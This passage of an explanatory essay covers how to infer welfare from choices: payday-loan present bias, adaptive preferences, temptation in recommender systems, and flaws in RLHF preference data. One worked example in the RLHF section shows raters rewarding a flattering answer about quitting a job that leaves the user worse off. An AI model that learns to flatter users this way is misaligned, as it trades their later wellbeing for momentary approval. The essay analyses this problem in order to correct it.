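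On average, borrowers valued the reward 30% more than such a person would, even though their other answers showed that they disliked risk. The fixed sum and the reward were both due within about 12 weeks, so needing cash urgently that day gave borrowers little reason to prefer one over the other. Combining these answers with the forecasts gives an average β between 0.74 and 0.83. Most borrowers therefore seem to have present bias and know it.

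This weakens the case for a ban, because someone who expects to borrow repeatedly can take the cost into account before accepting the first loan. Allcott and colleagues put their estimates into a model of borrowing and found that banning the loans made borrowers worse off. With loans capped at $500, borrowers in the model got 89 to 96% of the benefit that someone without present bias would get. In some versions of the model, limits on repeat borrowing made borrowers better off because they repaid faster, as their long-run preferences favoured.

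The forecasts are strong evidence because they can be checked against the database's record of what borrowers did next, but the conclusion about a ban depends more on the model. In earlier models, where people knew exactly how hard repayment would be, even slight naivety could cause large losses. Allcott and colleagues let that difficulty vary unpredictably, so a small forecasting error does only a little harm. They say they do not know whether their conclusions would hold under every alternative model.

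The averages also hide new borrowers, whose first loans are the choices we have most reason to set aside as mistaken. Telling them how often people like them borrow again would address that mistake directly. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Bertrand and Morse in which information about fees and repeat borrowing reduced borrowing. For experienced borrowers, a voluntary reward for staying out of debt fits their choices better than a ban, because they chose both the loan and an incentive not to take another.

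### When circumstances change what people want

All of these criteria start from choices, so they cannot detect a want that circumstances have suppressed. The woman who wanted 6 units of a good but was rationed to 4 may have stopped wanting a fifth after some years. She will then choose 4 on every date and under every default, even after the ration ends. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank 4 above 5, and Goldin and Reck would count her as consistent.

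The philosopher Jon Elster named this process after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he wrote that it happens without the person's knowledge, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. Psychologists have found a milder effect in experiments. People often rate an option more highly after choosing it and the rejected one less highly, mainly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain, according to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). Unlike the fox, those people could have had the option they rejected.

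The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to expect little and be content with it, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how they are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived. But the survey measured what people said about their health, and a widow who did not complain may still have wanted a doctor.

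In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a southern Indian village with no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. She concluded that governments should secure basic capabilities for everyone, such as health and education, whether or not people ask for them. This protects people who have stopped asking, but it lets whoever chooses the capabilities overrule those people.

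Other philosophers think outsiders are too quick to diagnose adapted wants. H. E. Baber argued in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that the women in Nussbaum's examples were making the best of bad options and would have taken better ones, so they did not prefer their deprivation. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that deprivation can produce harmful preferences but warns against assuming that poor women cannot judge their own interests. A woman who always eats last may believe she deserves less food, or she may be avoiding a quarrel with relatives whose support she needs. Khader wants development workers to discuss such preferences with people before trying to change them.

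In principle, the shadow price can be used to distinguish a constrained person, who still wants what she cannot have, from a person who has adapted and stopped wanting it. The constrained woman's shadow price was 2, twice the posted price, but a woman who has adapted would not pay even the posted price for more. A woman who never wanted more than 4 would not pay it either, so distinguishing her from the woman who has adapted takes evidence over time.

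| | Constrained | Adapted | Never wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay above the posted price for more | Yes | No | No |
| When the ration ends | Takes 6 at once | Takes 4 at first, perhaps more after trying it | Takes 4 |
| If the ration returns | Still wants 6 | May stop wanting more again | Wants 4 |

The last row comes from Elster's distinction between adapting and learning. Someone who has learned that she likes a fifth unit should still want it after it becomes unavailable, while someone whose want only adapted to its availability should stop wanting it. Observers can seldom reimpose a limit to check this, and doing so would often be wrong. They can instead compare people whose limits ended at different times, or ask people what they wanted before the limit began, although memories may adapt too.

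Willingness to pay is also a poor guide when people have almost no money. A woman who will not pay for clean water may want it badly but need the money for food. Offering her the water free for a few months, with no penalty for refusing, removes that trade-off. If she takes it at once, lack of money probably constrained her earlier choice. If she takes it only after seeing her neighbours use it, she may have adapted to living without it, or not known whether it was safe.

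## Use in recommender systems and language-model training

Companies that run recommender systems or train language models have to decide which preferences count, and they usually do so by choosing what to measure. A video platform that maximises viewing time counts the choices people make in the moment, and a company that trains a chatbot on quick ratings does much the same.

### When watching more means gaining less

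In 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user as having a reflective system, which decides whether to open an app, and an impulsive one, which decides whether to keep watching.

In a simple model, a woman opens a video app for a clip worth 5 to her. Each clip takes time she could spend on something worth 1. After every clip, her impulsive system makes her continue with probability p, so she watches 1/(1 − p) clips on average. The later clips are worth 0.6 each, so each one leaves her 0.4 worse off than if she had stopped.

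| Chance of carrying on (p) | Clips per visit | Her net gain from opening the app |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | −0.6, so she leaves it closed |

A platform that maximises viewing time would raise p to just under 0.91. She would then watch about 11 clips per visit and gain almost nothing. Her reflective system protects her only from visits that are bad overall, and only if she knows p. If she underestimates it, she will keep opening the app even when p is 0.92.

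Her viewing time rises fivefold from the first row to the third, so an analyst who saw only viewing time would count this as a success, even though her gain falls by almost 90%.

### Recommending what a person will choose

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give each item two values. Enrichment, u, is its benefit to the user by her own standards, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, and her options include activities off the platform.

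Suppose λ is 0.25, so temptation counts three times as much as enrichment. One evening her alternative is online gambling (u = 0, v = 7), which scores 5.25, and on another it is revising for an exam (u = 9, v = 3), which scores 4.5.

| Recommended video | Score | Enrichment if she could gamble | Enrichment if she could revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture (u = 8, v = 1) | 2.75 | 0 (she gambles) | 9 (she revises) |
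| Popular science (u = 6, v = 6) | 6.00 | 6 | 6 |
| Cats (u = 2, v = 9) | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

The best recommendations for the viewer are the popular science video on the first evening and the dull lecture on the second, because after the lecture she goes back to studying. If the platform shows all three videos at once, she watches the cat video on both evenings. Adding an option can therefore harm her, which cannot happen to people who always pick what is best for themselves.

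Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with good information should recommend, at each point, the one item that gives her the most expected enrichment:

P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she does not) × the average enrichment of her alternatives.

The platform has to estimate all of this. Anwar and colleagues assume that people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it, so ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do. If ratings give it a weight of 0.75 and choices 0.25, enrichment equals 1.5 times the rating score minus 0.5 times the choice score. The cat video scores 3.75 when she rates it and 7.25 when she chooses it, so the formula gives the correct enrichment of 2.

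But the platform does not know the weights either. It could assume that ratings measure only enrichment, put the cat video's enrichment at 3.75, and still match every rating and choice. To separate the two values any further, the method must rely on its other assumptions, mainly that a few numbers per user and per item determine both. The platform also has to find out, perhaps by survey, how enriching people's alternatives usually are.

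In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method produced more enrichment than four simpler ones. This held even when users' tastes were estimated from past choices and ratings, although the method was still given the average enrichment of their alternatives. Where the alternatives were tempting but poor, recommending what people would click on worked better than recommending what they would rate highly, because users passed over the highly rated items for something worse. Anwar and colleagues then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million real film ratings. MovieLens does not record which films people turned down, so they simulated those choices, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. Their method did best again, but the viewers were simulated to behave as the model assumes, and it has not yet been tested on real viewers.

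### Steering the algorithm by refusing

Users can also try to train the platform. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. As in the 2022 model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive system determines for how long. The platform maximises engagement, and it shows tempting items by default because enough other users like them.

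Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to her and a calmer one 10. If she refuses a tempting item, she gets nothing this time. But the users who really prefer such items never refuse them, so the platform can infer her type and show her calmer items from then on. If she gives each item a weight of γ relative to the one before, refusing pays when γ × 10 is more than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed

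r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(tempting)).

In this example, the user must look at least 5 items ahead to resist the tempting item. If that item were worth 9, she would have to look 10 items ahead, since she would gain less from each later recommendation. A user who looks less far ahead gives in and watches what the platform prefers.

A button that signals disinterest can reduce this burden, provided that pressing it takes the user a little effort. If that effort is 0.5 and tempting items hold her attention twice as long as calm ones, the horizon she needs falls from 5 items to 3.25.

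Shirali's user discounts at a constant rate, and present bias would make her task harder. Suppose she also has a β of 0.8 and is naive. Refusing now rather than next time would get her a calm item one step sooner. That is worth at most 0.8 × 10, or 8, to her today, but she would have to give up 8 today. So she always plans to start refusing next time, however far ahead she looks.

The model also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. Shirali cites experiments in which people changed their behaviour to shape later recommendations, but has not tested the horizon on people.

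### What people do online

Film rentals give some of the clearest evidence that people plan to watch one film and then watch another. Anwar and colleagues describe a study by Milkman and others of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, which found that customers did not watch films in the order they had queued them. Similarly, one of the three writers of *Recommendation and Temptation* rented "Lawrence of Arabia", returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

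Demand for self-imposed limits is closer to a test of self-control. In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants an optional tool for limiting their future phone use, and those participants' use fell substantially. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The model behind this estimate also has to account for habit, because people who were paid to use their phones less continued to use them less after the payments stopped.

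Other studies compare what people engage with and what they say they value. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this in an audit of Twitter, now X. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, users were more satisfied with political posts selected by their stated preferences than with those selected for engagement, which also contained more antisocial material. However, ranking by stated preferences may show people more of what they already agree with.

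Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that a rating company considers unreliable. The participants then each built a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds had better sources, and the participants found them more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study does not measure how common the gap is.

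This kind of gap is weaker evidence of present bias than a demand for limits is. Someone may say she wants serious news because it sounds respectable, or open a bad article to see why her friends are angry about it. Building a feed for another person resembles planning in advance, since the builder has no temptation to resist, but she may also think that other people should read better news than she does.

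### What RLHF assumes

Language models learn from ratings more often than from viewing time. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula is the Boltzmann-rational rule for two options:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r(A) − r(B)))).

With α = 1, an answer whose reward is 1 higher than its rival's is chosen 73% of the time. Developers assume that the language model should maximise r, the same reward that explains a quick judgment.

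Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job. A flattering answer feels 1 unit better to read than a frank one, but following it leaves her 2 units worse off a month later. If raters respond only to how the answers feel, they prefer the flattering one in 73% of comparisons, and it gets the higher reward. Hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of how the answers feel, but it would still leave out the later harm.

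A rater may prefer the flattering answer for reasons other than present bias. She may not foresee the consequences, or may not care about them because the job is not hers. Most research on RLHF concerns rater errors other than present bias.

### Ratings that change

One such problem is that raters may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use scores out of 100. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By that measure, 20% of the repeated ratings in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

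The second figure overstates the problem. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts by similarity, and in four of their seven matched pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three equivalent pairs, which are a fairer test, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different technical words.

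Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person had given clearly different scores to identical answers. They judged that the rater had no real preference to report in 25 of these cases. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

These inconsistencies can change aggregate results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged material to be 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters are not necessarily right, since someone who rates everything 100 will never contradict herself, just as a shopper who is always hungry at the market can pass GARP. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing the inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

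None of this measures present bias. Random ratings are inconsistent without favouring the present, and a rater whose present bias led them to always prefer the more soothing answer would pass every consistency check.

### Giving less weight to suspect judgments

If some judgments are more reliable than others, a developer can give each one its own α. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

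α = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which α falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets an α of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The reward model treats the second choice as almost random and learns little from it.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions known to trigger biases, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, the language model gave the right answer 42% of the time before training. Ordinary training on the biased choices cut this to about 2%, while training with the adjusted α raised it to 68%. The gain depended on how often the judge detected the bias. For biases it detected more than 85% of the time, the adjusted method beat ordinary training by over 80 percentage points. For the four it detected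 less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

The smaller set covers eight biases, but not present bias. Extending the method to present bias would require the judge to know which of a person's conflicting preferences counts, a problem that most of the eight do not raise. For example, one of the eight leads people to think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which probability theory shows is wrong, but no such theory shows whether it is wrong to take 100 dollars today instead of 110 in a month.

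Down-weighting also discards information that a better model could use. If a woman has a β of 0.9 and takes 100 today over 120 in a month, her choice reflects her bias, but it also shows that her δ is below 0.93.

Raters' beliefs can distort a comparison even when their judgment is sound. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car drives imperfectly, training it on her preference may lead it to drive off the cliff. In their study, changing what human raters believed about a system's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. An observer who did not know those beliefs could mistake the resulting preferences for a taste for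 speed or caution.

### Rating an answer after using it

People can often judge advice better once they have followed it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

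Trust fell by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and 32 of the 40 trust ratings that changed went down. This is suggestive but weak evidence. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other four reported measures reached significance. If nothing had really changed and the five measures were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would reach significance. The ratings came from only eight people, and most of the conversations the extension captured were about homework.

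The participants' explanations mostly concern new information. One had relied on ChatGPT when she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Her first rating reflected a false belief rather than a tendency to undervalue the future. A test for present bias would hold the information fixed. For example, people could rate the same advice twice, once when they would have to act on it next month and again when they had to act on it that day.

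Waiting to see an answer's real consequences before judging it is slow, so in 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a plausible account of what happens to a user who follows the answer. In tests that included shopping and restaurant advice, models trained this way served users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF. The method addresses evaluators' bad forecasts of these consequences. It might also weaken present bias, because evaluators consider the immediate and later results together and at a distance from both. Its value depends on whether the simulation includes the consequences that matter.

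### Response times as extra evidence

A person's choice shows which answer she preferred, and the time she took to choose may show how strongly she preferred it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of many anonymous raters.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 25% prefer B by 5. B is better by 0.5 on average, but with α = 1, A wins 55% of comparisons. If every rater instead preferred A by 0.2, A would also win 55%. When each rater is anonymous and answers once, no number of choices can distinguish the two groups, so the average preference is not identified.

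Echenique and colleagues assume that people decide by a drift-diffusion process, a standard model in psychology. Noisy evidence builds up in a person's mind, moving towards the better option at a speed, v, equal to the difference in utility. She decides when the evidence reaches a threshold. If we ignore the timing, this gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann-rational rule. With α = 1, the average decision time in the model's units is

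tanh(v/2) / (2v).

Response times distinguish the two groups when their choices do not. A rater with a difference of 1 takes 0.23 on average, and one with a difference of 5 takes 0.10. In the divided group, people who choose B therefore take about 0.16 on average, and those who choose A take 0.23. In the group where everyone slightly prefers A, people take 0.25 on average whichever option they choose.

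When people share the same preference, v is the average score divided by twice the average response time, where each choice of A scores 1 and each choice of B scores −1. But for the divided group, this formula gives 0.25 in favour of A, which is the wrong sign. Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each person's score by a weight that depends on that person's response time. They choose the weights so that the results average to the true mean preference whatever the mix of people. They also estimate the threshold from the response times.

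The method, which uses response times as well as choices, was tested on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and 10 dollars after a delay of up to a year. It had to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay from a sample of anonymous choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the choice-only method levelled off at about 0.993 or 0.994. The improvement was small because choices alone already did well. The target average was itself estimated from each person's choices, so the test shows that response times help to recover that average, but not that the average is what people want.

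The test did not measure present bias, which would appear as an extra drop in value at even the shortest delay. Echenique and colleagues' formula has no term for such a drop. It describes each choice only by the difference between the two sums and the length of the delay, and assumes that every extra day of waiting matters equally. Using response times might even add to the error, because someone who finds an immediate reward very tempting may take it quickly, and the method would then count her choice as a strong preference.

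Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study whether response times help a model learn a new person's tastes from a few examples. They prove that a simplified one-layer neural network cannot convert choice frequencies back into preferences for every possible person. This result is narrower than their claim that learning tastes from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Repeated choices by one Boltzmann-rational person do reveal the strength of her preferences, because she errs less often when they are stronger.

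The experiments support the practical claim better. In data from 42 people choosing between gambles over foods, a small language model was given 16 choices by someone unlike the people in its training data. It predicted that person's other choices correctly 63% of the time without response times and 71% with them. When it was given 4 choices instead of 16, response times raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

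Standard datasets for training language models do not record response times, although Echenique and colleagues point out that recording them would cost almost nothing. Interpreting them would be harder, because reading two long answers takes time whatever the reader thinks of them. The main method also assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, but raters paid per comparison have a reason to set theirs low.

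### The limits on users and raters

Hurried raters have a limited budget of time. Suppose a thorough answer is worth 10 and takes 10 minutes to read, while a brief one is worth 6 and takes 2. A rater whose time is worth 1 a minute gains nothing from the thorough answer and 4 from the brief one. A user whose time is worth 0.25 a minute gains 7.5 from the thorough answer and 5.5 from the brief one. A reward model trained on the rater's choices would favor the brief answer, which is the wrong one for this user. The value of a minute here works like the shadow price of a rationed good, and an observer who ignores it will wrongly conclude that the rater chose the brief answer out of a preference for brevity rather than a lack of time.

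None of the RLHF methods above models this limit or the rater's pay. Ghafouri and colleagues note that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they do not estimate its effect. Dandekar and colleagues model limits on what the trained system can do, but not limits on its raters. The available options also restrict what raters can reveal. A rater who sees two poor answers can only show which is less bad, and the developer's own model usually wrote both.

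Some recommender research also considers what a user gives up by following a recommendation. Anwar and colleagues include what else the person could be doing, and Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, subtract the time and money spent getting there. Suppose a restaurant across town would give a man 20 units of enjoyment. The 40-minute drive takes away 12 units, at 0.3 per minute, and paying for fuel and parking takes away another 10, so he ends up 2 units worse off than if he had stayed at home. Uğurel and Yabe propose recommending an outing only if it will probably leave the user better off, or only if it is unlikely to be much worse than the best alternative. They let the value of time vary with income and test their rules on simulated travellers.

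Even so, their formula treats money as a cost that lowers utility, not as a limit on what a person can afford. If a woman never visits the restaurant because she cannot pay for it, a system that learned her tastes from her visits could infer that she dislikes the food.

Developers could test for such limits by randomly giving some raters more time or a flat fee, or by adding a third answer to some comparisons, and seeing whether the choices change. If raters switch to longer answers when they have more time, their earlier choices reflected time pressure. If they still choose the brief ones, they are more likely to want brevity.
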